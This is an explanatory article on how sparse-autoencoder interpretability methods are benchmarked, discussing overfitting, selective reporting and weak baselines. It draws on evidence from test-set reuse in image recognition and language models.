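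Models trained on chess and Othello, where the board supplies known features, provide the closest thing to a held-out test. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had no significant advantage over four other designs on these models, and did slightly worse on chess when L0 was high. They point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. Board games are also very different from the language tasks in SAEBench, so the result limits how widely the advantage applies but isn't evidence of overfitting.

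### Balancing two faults

Matryoshka training can make a different fault worse. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, which they call hedging.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for two features at right angles, a parent and a child, and the child is present in one-fifth of the cases where the parent is. If the latent outputs only the parent, the average squared error in those cases is 0.20. If it outputs the parent plus 0.2 of the child, the error falls to 0.16. Training therefore rewards the mixture, even though the latent no longer represents one concept. In a similar experiment, an SAE learned the parent with about a quarter as much of the child mixed in.

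Chanin and colleagues then measured hedging in SAEs trained on language models. They added 64 latents to an existing SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE behave like narrow SAEs, so they concluded that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The evidence for this conclusion comes from a toy model and ordinary narrow SAEs, but the mechanism is clear.

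Goodharting could happen this way without anyone trying to exploit a benchmark. SAEBench measures absorption but not hedging, so a developer who tuned only for absorption could increase hedging without noticing. Metrics such as TPP may detect some of the damage indirectly, and Matryoshka SAEs did well on TPP, so accepting more hedging in exchange for less absorption may still have been worthwhile.

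Hedging makes a parent latent respond more strongly when a child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiplied each level's loss by an adjustable weight, hoping the two errors would cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect SAE. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

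For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. They trained ten seeds for each multiplier and compared them on SAEBench metrics. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and the number of latents needed per letter. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers. The researchers say they don't fully understand this, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing.

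The choice of metric can therefore determine the design. Bussmann and colleagues also tried giving less weight to the inner levels, but rejected it because absorption and SCR got worse. They used a different weighting, so the two results don't contradict each other. A team that tuned on TPP would move away from equal weights, while a team that tuned on SCR would have much less reason to.

The hedging study benefits from averaging over ten seeds, which cuts the noise, and therefore the inflation from choosing the best multiplier, to about a third of its single-run size. The team also built a new probing dataset from sentences labelled with parts of speech, which SAEBench doesn't cover. Parts of speech are very general concepts, so they suit a test of the inner levels. However, the paper presents this dataset in the same sweep as the other metrics and doesn't describe it as held out. The new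 dataset would have tested transfer if the team had chosen the multiplier of 0.75 from the SAEBench scores alone and then tested it on parts of speech.

### Whitening the activations

A change with few settings to tune leaves less room for overfitting. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) rescale the model's activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, then train the SAE on the result. Researchers in classical sparse coding have whitened their data this way since the 1990s. The transformation is reversed before reconstruction error is measured.

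Sarawatula and Klindt took their training settings from SAEBench and compared SAEs with and without whitening. Their listed settings give 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and eight pairs of TopK SAEs, split between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average scores.

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
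| SCR, *N* = 20 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, *N* = 20 | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The paper's summary highlights gains of 54% on SCR and 372% on TPP, both for ReLU SAEs. These SAEs started from very low scores and, even with whitening, remained below ordinary TopK SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the changes in SCR and TPP weren't statistically significant.

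A difference in L0 might explain part of this contrast. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so both SAEs in a pair have the same target L0. For the ReLU pairs, Sarawatula and Klindt matched the sparsity penalty, which they applied in the whitened space, where the activations have a different scale. The same penalty could therefore produce a different L0, and that alone would change SCR and TPP. Comparing the ReLU SAEs at equal L0 would show whether L0 contributes to the contrast.

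The gain in sparse probing is more convincing. It is about 0.055 for both designs, and the TopK result can't be due to a different L0. But apart from a two-dimensional simulation, all of the paper's tests use SAEBench, and the probing gain comes from the original five datasets. Whitening might help SAEs isolate concepts in general, or mainly the concepts in those datasets.

The same limit applies to the SAE ensembles that Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed. Their main results on spurious correlations reuse SAEBench's profession pairs.

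### Repairing a fault and fitting a score

Matryoshka training, loss balancing and whitening were each introduced with a reason to expect an improvement, which makes them more credible than settings found by trial and error. A proposed mechanism can also be tested outside the suite. If nested dictionaries prevent absorption, a general latent for female names should keep firing on "Lily" even when the SAE has a separate latent for "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues found this in a small model trained on children's stories. But no theory predicted that five levels would be better than ten, so only the scores support that choice.

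Reducing absorption doesn't guarantee that an SAE becomes more useful. Matryoshka training targets the same fault that the absorption metric was designed to detect, so a better score mainly confirms that the training reduced absorption. Evidence of wider benefits has to come from other tests, such as probing or editing a model.

Later researchers often build on whichever design scored best. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, cites Matryoshka SAEs' strong results on probing and spurious correlation removal as a reason to start from them, then tries to make their latents more consistent between training runs. Chanin says this process compounds into real progress when the metrics rank SAEs reliably, and wastes effort when they don't. A new paper can also inherit choices fitted to the suite, even if its authors ran the suite only once.

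Later work doesn't always keep such small choices, however. Google DeepMind later released a second Gemma Scope collection, which includes Matryoshka SAEs trained, to Chanin's knowledge, with randomly drawn level sizes. Bussmann and colleagues had rejected that option, partly because it scored slightly lower.

### Measuring the gap directly

None of these papers measures how much of a tuned SAE's lead survives on new tasks of the same kind, and Chanin's audit doesn't either. The two versions of sparse probing make such an experiment possible:

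1. Choose 20 settings of one design, such as different numbers of levels and loss multipliers, and keep L0 fixed. Train each setting from three seeds.
2. Pick the setting with the highest average accuracy on the five original probing datasets.
3. Train the winner and an untuned baseline again, from five new seeds each.
4. Score these ten SAEs on the original datasets and on the sae-probes tasks that don't overlap with them.

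Step 4 should use the same procedure to train every probe. Otherwise, a difference between the two sets of tasks might come from the probes. If *S* is average accuracy on the original datasets and *T* is average accuracy on the new tasks, the overfitting gap is

$$G = (S_{\mathrm{tuned}} - S_{\mathrm{base}}) - (T_{\mathrm{tuned}} - T_{\mathrm{base}})$$

If the tuned SAE leads by 0.030 on the original datasets and by 0.010 on the new tasks, then *G* is 0.020, and two-thirds of the lead failed to transfer. *G* measures the part of the lead that is specific to the original datasets. The new seeds in step 3 separate this overfitting from luck, because any fall in the winner's score on the original datasets between steps 2 and 3 reflects lucky training or evaluation runs.

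The experiment could detect a gap as small as about 0.013 with five SAEs on each side and the reseed noise that Chanin measured. Variation between training seeds would raise that minimum. At Chanin's speeds, the 70 training runs would take about 210 hours on one graphics card, and the scoring would take up to 50 more. In his audit, evaluating SAEs at different stages of training alone took 500 to 650 hours.

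The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, which could shrink every SAE's lead. To reduce this problem, the researchers could score all 60 SAEs from step 1 on every task, then draw five tasks at random, pick the SAE that scores best on those, and check it on the rest. They could repeat this thousands of times without training anything new. Because the draws are random, the chosen tasks would on average be as difficult as the others. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 20 settings would also show how quickly the gap grows as a team tries more versions.

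A gap of zero would show that tuning on the five datasets finds SAEs that are better for probing in general. It wouldn't rule out Goodharting, since shuffling an SAE's decoder doesn't change its score on either version of sparse probing. The best-scoring SAE would also need to pass a test that uses the decoder, such as RAVEL.

A partial check is possible without training new SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues have released theirs, and sae-probes takes 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once it has stored the language model's activations. Anyone could therefore test whether Matryoshka's small lead on the original probing datasets also appears on the larger set. Sarawatula and Klindt could run the same test on the SAEs they have already trained to see how much of the 0.055 gain from whitening remains.

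## How do selective reporting and weak baselines inflate results?

Published results can overstate a method's performance even if nobody has tuned it against the benchmark suite, because its developers choose which tasks and settings to report and which baselines to compare it with. Repeating the published experiment does not reveal selective reporting or weak baselines.

Selective reporting alone can make a new method look better than an equally good old one. Suppose a new SAE is as good as an old one, and chance decides which scores higher on each of SAEBench's eight metrics. If the metrics were independent, the new SAE would win on at least three about 86% of the time. A paper could report only those three, and every number in it would be correct. The real metrics are correlated, so wins would tend to occur together, but SCR and TPP are each measured at several values of *N*, which gives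 a team more results to choose from.

### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tasks in a benchmark can change which model ranks first. They re-ranked more than 55 models on different combinations of tasks from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three.

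The choice of benchmark tasks can favor some methods even when nobody cheats. Once a research community settles on certain tasks, the methods that suit those tasks look best, and other researchers put more work into improving them. Dehghani and colleagues ask how far a different class of methods might have got with the same effort. They use the harsher phrase "rigging the lottery" for fields such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers have more freedom to pick benchmarks that suit their model.

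SAE research falls between these cases. It has a standard benchmark suite, but Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining its metrics into one score, so each team still decides which ones to report.

The SuperGLUE result is limited because many of the 55 models were variants of one basic design. Some of the six winners may have been so nearly tied that a small change in the average would swap them. But most papers on SAE design also compare close variants, so the warning applies especially to them.

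A small set of tasks can still give a reliable ranking if researchers choose it well. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) measures how closely shortened benchmarks reproduce the full ranking. With randomly chosen tasks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.54 to about 0.99. With tasks of medium difficulty, it averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. These results concern AI agents, and nobody knows whether choosing tasks of medium difficulty would work as well for SAEs. Such a rule is useful because a team can fix it before seeing how its own method scores.

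Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* compares a benchmark to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. It reports a strong trade-off between how diverse a benchmark is and how well its ranking withstands irrelevant changes.

A count of wins, such as "best on five of eight metrics", depends partly on which other SAEs the team included. Suppose SAE A comes first on five metrics and SAE B on the other three. Someone then adds a near-copy of A that narrowly beats A on three of those five metrics. A now has two wins, while B and the copy have three each. B has moved ahead of A, although neither has changed.

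### Which metrics do papers report?

Three recent papers show how much the selection varies. Sarawatula and Klindt study whitening. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tests whether an SAE still works after pruning removes half of the language model's weights. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, trains language models on their own output for five generations and tracks what happens to their SAEs.

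| Metric | Whitening | Pruning | Self-consuming training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse probing, original version | *k* = 1 | No | *k* = 1, 2 and 5 |
| sae-probes | No | No | No |
| Absorption | No | Yes | No |
| Automated interpretability | No | No | No |
| RAVEL | No | No | No |
| Unlearning | No | No | No |
| SCR and TPP | *N* = 20 | *N* = 10, with other values in an appendix | Six values of *N* |

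All three papers report SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin advised against in May 2026, and none reports sae-probes, the metric he found most reliable.

Sarawatula and Klindt, who wrote before that advice appeared, say they chose their five metrics because these best capture reconstruction and interpretability and are robust for models with fewer than two billion parameters. That is a good reason to leave out absorption for Pythia-160M, because SAEBench warns that the absorption score is reliable only for models with at least two billion parameters. It is a weaker reason for Gemma-2-2B, because Karvonen and colleagues report absorption for that model themselves.

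How the paper summarises its results matters more than which metrics it uses. Its list of contributions gives the SCR and TPP gains for ReLU SAEs but the 7.3% sparse probing gain for TopK SAEs, so each figure is the larger of the two available. Averaging over both designs, weighted by the number of SAEs, would reduce the SCR gain from 54% to about 23% and the TPP gain from 372% to about 74%. The paper prints both sets of results in full, but someone who reads only the opening pages will get an inflated picture.

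The pruning study came out in August 2026, three months after Chanin's audit, and the self-consuming study came out later. Neither cites the audit, so neither explains why its results should be trusted despite the problems with SCR and TPP. The pruning study may well have been under way before the audit appeared.

The omission probably doesn't change the pruning study's main conclusion. Gupte and colleagues compare magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, with Wanda and SparseGPT, which also use the model's activations. They leave the SAE itself unchanged. The table gives the average scores over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

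| Model | SCR, *N* = 10 | TPP, *N* = 10 | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.284 | 0.045 | 0.084 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| Wanda | 0.250 | 0.033 | 0.079 |
| SparseGPT | 0.230 | 0.033 | 0.083 |

Magnitude pruning clearly does the most damage, as measured by SCR and TPP. Averaging over 26 layers removes much of the noise, and the reconstruction scores show the same result. SCR also works best for detecting damage, since it was one of the scores that fell to zero when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder. His strongest evidence against SCR concerned its use for ranking intact SAEs.

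But Gupte and colleagues claim more than their results support. They state that the ordering of the methods holds "without exception" across all eight metrics and all 26 layers. In their layer-by-layer results, magnitude pruning has the best SCR of the three methods in three layers and the best TPP in four. At layers 22 and 23, its SCR is higher than the unpruned model's by about 0.04, which is more than the 0.031 needed for a reliable difference based on Chanin's figures. Magnitude pruning also lowers absorption slightly on average, which counts as an improvement. They also say that SparseGPT does at least as well as Wanda on SCR at every value of *N*, but Wanda is ahead at *N* = 10 in the table above.

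The paper also argues that reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP are "jointly sufficient" to cover every relevant way an SAE can fail, but apart from the spelling task, they include no test of whether a probe can still find a named concept in one or a few latents. The paper reports SCR and TPP at *N* = 10 partly because this value separated the pruning methods most clearly, and choosing it for this reason tends to make the effect look larger. However, the appendix shows results for the other values, and magnitude pruning comes last on average at all of them.

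Gupte and colleagues rely much less on the disputed metrics in their study of self-consuming training. Their main measure of whether concepts stay concentrated in a few latents is sparse probing, and they treat SCR and TPP as "complementary evidence". They report six values of *N* and note that TPP showed no clear pattern on Gemma-2-2B. This is a good example of full reporting, because showing only SCR would have made the results look tidier.

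Gupte and colleagues' clearest result is that probes using only one latent of a Pythia-160M SAE lost accuracy on the original five datasets. In Chanin's tests on similar SAEs, the training seed accounted for most of the variation in that score. Gupte and colleagues adapted each SAE with three seeds but trained each series of language models only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary in another series. Testing on the larger sae-probes set would have been a useful check.

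### Do autoencoders beat ordinary probes?

Comparing SAEs with each other can't show whether anyone should use one. SAEBench's baseline, a probe on individual channels of the model's activations, is a fair comparison for testing whether single units represent concepts. But it is a weak baseline for finding the best way to detect a concept, because someone with 4,000 labelled examples would train a probe on all the channels together.

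The difference-in-means direction is a stronger baseline that still uses only one direction. SAEBench chooses latents by comparing averages on positive and negative examples, and a researcher can do the same with raw activations by subtracting the negative average from the positive one. This requires the same labels but no SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues put SAEs up against a much stronger set of rivals. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their ordinary methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained directly on the activations. They expected SAEs to help most where good data were lacking, since a ready-made list of concepts might make up for it. They therefore tested four difficult conditions as well as the normal one:

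- Few training examples.
- Far more examples of one class than of the other.
- Wrong labels on some of the training examples.
- Test data that differ systematically from the training data.

An SAE probe will beat ordinary probes on some datasets by luck, so a team that counted the datasets where its SAE probe won would seem to find a benefit even if there were none.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a researcher who has several methods to choose from. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes didn't consistently improve test performance in any of the four difficult conditions, as it should have if SAEs offered something new.

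Some of their early results looked more promising. In one, an SAE probe that combined latents from every token in a passage seemed to beat ordinary probes, which saw only the activations at the last token. Most of the advantage disappeared when the team gave the ordinary method access to all the tokens, through a probe that learns which ones to attend to. The first comparison had changed two things at once, because the SAE probe also used activations from more tokens.

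SAEs also seemed good at exposing faults in a dataset, such as wrong labels and misleading shortcuts, but the team again found that simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. In the Bias in Bios experiments, a later test showed that deleting the gendered words also worked about as well as using an SAE.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

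This is strong evidence about detecting a known concept with labelled examples, because the SAEs lost to an older method that needs less compute. However, the two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, and both relied heavily on SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Chanin is more hopeful and takes such comparisons as a reason to look for better SAE designs. Neither study rules that out, but a new design has to close the gap with ordinary probes as well as beat the previous SAE.

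### Steering a model with latents

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, so that its output expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using sets of 500 concepts taken from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. It tested how well each method detected each concept in text and how well it made the model express that concept while answering an ordinary instruction.

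For steering, a language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the question gets a zero. Wu and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half, which avoids the selection problem in SAEBench's unlearning metric.

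For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of about 0.89, compared with 0.24 for difference-in-means and 0.17 for SAEs. For detection, difference-in-means was best, with an average of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while SAEs scored 0.70. Wu and colleagues also introduced their own method, which scored 0.54 on steering. They had an interest in seeing it do well, but the case against SAEs doesn't depend on it, because two simple methods they did not invent also beat SAEs.

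The comparison gave the SAEs less information than some of the other methods. Difference-in-means learned each concept from labelled examples, while the standard SAE method used only the latent whose automatic description matched the concept, so it was likely to fail if the description was wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the latent, the SAE's detection score rose above 0.9, but steering did not improve. Most of the gap in detection therefore came from choosing the wrong latent.

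Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found that some latents respond to a concept in the text the model reads and others influence what it writes, but few do both well. Choosing a latent by the text that activates it therefore tends to select the wrong kind for steering. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which they describe as competitive with supervised methods.

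This reply shows that AxBench partly measured a poor way of choosing latents. But a threefold improvement on 0.17 would give about 0.5, still well below prompting. Discarding latents can also remove concepts. If the only latent for a concept is discarded because it has little effect on the output, users can't steer the model toward that concept, and an average over the remaining concepts hides the failure. For a fair comparison, the rival methods would need to be tested on the same reduced list of concepts.

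Prompting can't always replace steering, because a researcher may want to change a model's activations to learn what a direction does. AxBench measures how well each method controls the output, so its results are most informative about SAEs as a practical tool for control.

### Finding concepts that nobody named

Probing and steering benchmarks start from a concept that somebody has already named. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong use for SAEs. A supervised probe can't help with a concept that nobody has labeled. On this view, the negative results for SAEs are correct, but they concern a task for which better tools already existed.

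The distinction fits most of the evidence above and the original case for SHIFT. SAEs still need to be compared with other methods, though. A researcher looking for unknown concepts could also group similar texts, or give a language model a few hundred examples and ask what distinguishes them. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for faults in datasets, a small discovery problem, simpler methods did about as well as SAEs.

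A comparison with other methods provides some evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to suggest what distinguishes, for example, headlines that attract many readers from those that don't. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the baselines, and it needed far less compute than recent methods built on language models. Several of the same researchers also wrote the argument for using SAEs for discovery, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

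Their SAEs worked on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. The result therefore supports using SAEs to find patterns in a collection of documents. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can find unknown concepts that a language model uses internally. A direct test would give one group of researchers an SAE and another group the best available alternatives, tell neither what to look for, and count how many real properties of the model each group finds in the same amount of time.

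## What do mainstream machine-learning benchmarks show about reused test sets?

Nobody has yet measured how much of the progress on SAEBench would carry over to new tasks. Image-recognition researchers have better evidence. They competed on the same public test sets for about a decade, and some of them then rebuilt those sets to measure the effect of reuse. Statistical theory suggests that reuse could have caused serious overfitting, but in image recognition it mostly didn't. Language-model benchmarks have a worse record.

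### Methods chosen in advance

Suppose researchers fix *k* methods before they see any test results, and then measure the accuracy of each on the same *n* test items. Each measured accuracy will differ a little from the true one, meaning the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that any one measurement is wrong by more than ε. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, add up that chance over all *k* methods:

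$$\Pr(\text{any error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 test items, 100 methods and a 5% risk, ε is about 0.064, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 measured accuracies are within 6.4 percentage points of their true values. Testing 10,000 methods instead of 100 raises ε only to 0.080, because ε depends on the logarithm of *k*. Halving ε takes four times as many items. A test set can therefore be reused for many methods if they really are fixed in advance.

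### Methods chosen after seeing scores

The bound no longer applies once earlier scores influence later methods. Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with a deliberate attack on a leaderboard whose yes-or-no answers are hidden:

1. The attacker submits *k* random lists of answers.
2. She keeps the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, she takes a majority vote among the lists she kept, and submits the result.

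Each random list she keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. This inflates her score by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of random lists and *n* is the number of test items. With 1,000 items, she would score about 57% using 100 lists and about 64% using 400. She would still score 50% on new items, because she has learned nothing about the task.

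A developer who tries many small changes, keeps every one that raised the score and combines them at the end is following much the same procedure as someone who does this with random answers. This produces a larger error than reporting the best of *k* equally good methods, where the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who unintentionally overfits to a test set by reusing it. She had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes were random noise and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, used the test data to confirm each correlation, and combined the 500 strongest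 into one classifier. Its accuracy on the test data was over 63%.

Her mistake was to score the final classifier on the same test data she had used to check every attribute. Many people would still consider her careful, because she checked the attributes on separate data.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to keep using one test set safely. The organisers hide the test set, which statisticians also call a holdout, behind an algorithm named Thresholdout. The analyst can see all of the training data but can only ask Thresholdout about the holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm does the following:

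1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she has overfitted the training data. The algorithm returns the holdout answer with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
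5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any single record. If no answer depends much on any one test item, the analyst can't tailor her classifier to the items in the holdout. She can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them count against the budget.

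In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The answers were less precise, however, because they could be off by about the threshold of 0.04.

The mathematical guarantee also needs far more data than most benchmarks have. With a budget of ten, the theorem taken literally requires about 14 million test items to keep 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with much looser settings. For a test set of 1,000 items, Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution, but it offers no useful guarantee.

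### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, gives up on scoring every submission accurately. It only tries to keep an accurate record of the best score so far:

1. The organisers hide the test labels and choose a step size, such as 0.01.
2. A team submits a method, and the software scores it.
3. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the software publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
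4. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

A team therefore can't learn from small fluctuations. With a step of 0.01, its published score can improve at most about 100 times, however often it submits, so the leaderboard reveals little about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows at worst like (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which rises far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(*k*/*n*) does.

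Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so they also offer a version that sets it from the data. It compares the new method with the old best item by item, calculates the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 150 of 1,000 items, *s* is about 0.39 and the step is about 0.012, so the new method needs a net gain of at least 13 correct answers. This is a lenient test, with roughly a 15% significance level.

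Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The new rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few swaps in the top ten. The trial shows that the Ladder does little harm, but it couldn't test whether the Ladder helps, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the Ladder's error rate from about *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4) by adding randomness. Ignoring constants, the error for 1,000 items falls from 0.10 to 0.06, which is still larger than most differences between SAE designs.

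### Rebuilding two famous test sets

The theory describes the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two of the most popular image benchmarks to study the effect of years of real reuse. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new images. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

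| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues give three possible causes for such a drop: the models may have overfit to the old test items, the new items may be harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. The samples are large enough to rule out bad luck as the main cause.

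To separate the other two explanations, adaptive overfitting and harder new images, the team compared older models with newer ones. The newer models came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop more, but it dropped less. Each one-point gain on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The team also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing the easiest of the new images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

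The figure of 1.7 should be interpreted with some caution, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. On the new test set, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's only doubled. The model rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on how accuracy is scaled, and they hardly changed.

*ImageNot* (2024) tests the rankings much more severely. It uses a dataset as large as ImageNet but with 1,000 different classes, chosen to avoid any close to the originals. The images were selected from a huge web collection by their captions alone. Image-classification models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements. Researchers using ImageNet had therefore found designs that were better at recognising pictures in general.

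Kaggle competitions provide evidence from many other kinds of data. During a competition, participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set. Kaggle then picks the winners using a separate test set, which it uses only once, at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, compared results on the two sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

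One exception is a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, with close to 2,000 participants, where the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically. Its public score had a sharp peak that was missing from the private data.

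### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

Another reason is that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same pictures, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found. This reduces the effect of chance on comparisons between models, because only the pictures that exactly one model gets right can affect the difference between two scores. If two models are each 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently, exactly one is right on 32% of the pictures. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If exactly one is right on only 15% of the pictures, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points.

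The paper does not establish why classifiers are so similar or whether they are also similar outside image classification. Its explanation holds only if later methods make much the same mistakes as earlier ones.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) asks why benchmarks worked even though their users ignored the statistical advice to keep test sets locked away. In an article of the same title, he says the field got away with it "mostly by sheer luck". He also concludes that rankings, unlike absolute scores, carry over from one dataset to another.

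### Language models and seen tests

The reassuring evidence comes from models whose training data researchers controlled. Developers now train language models on much of the public web, which may include the test questions and answers. Hardt argues that this undermines even the rankings, because a worse model may score higher if its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared.

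Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new questions, without using language models, to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics questions. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K on properties such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people answer correctly. In the final version of the paper, accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families did worse on the new questions at almost every size, while the leading commercial models showed little or no drop.

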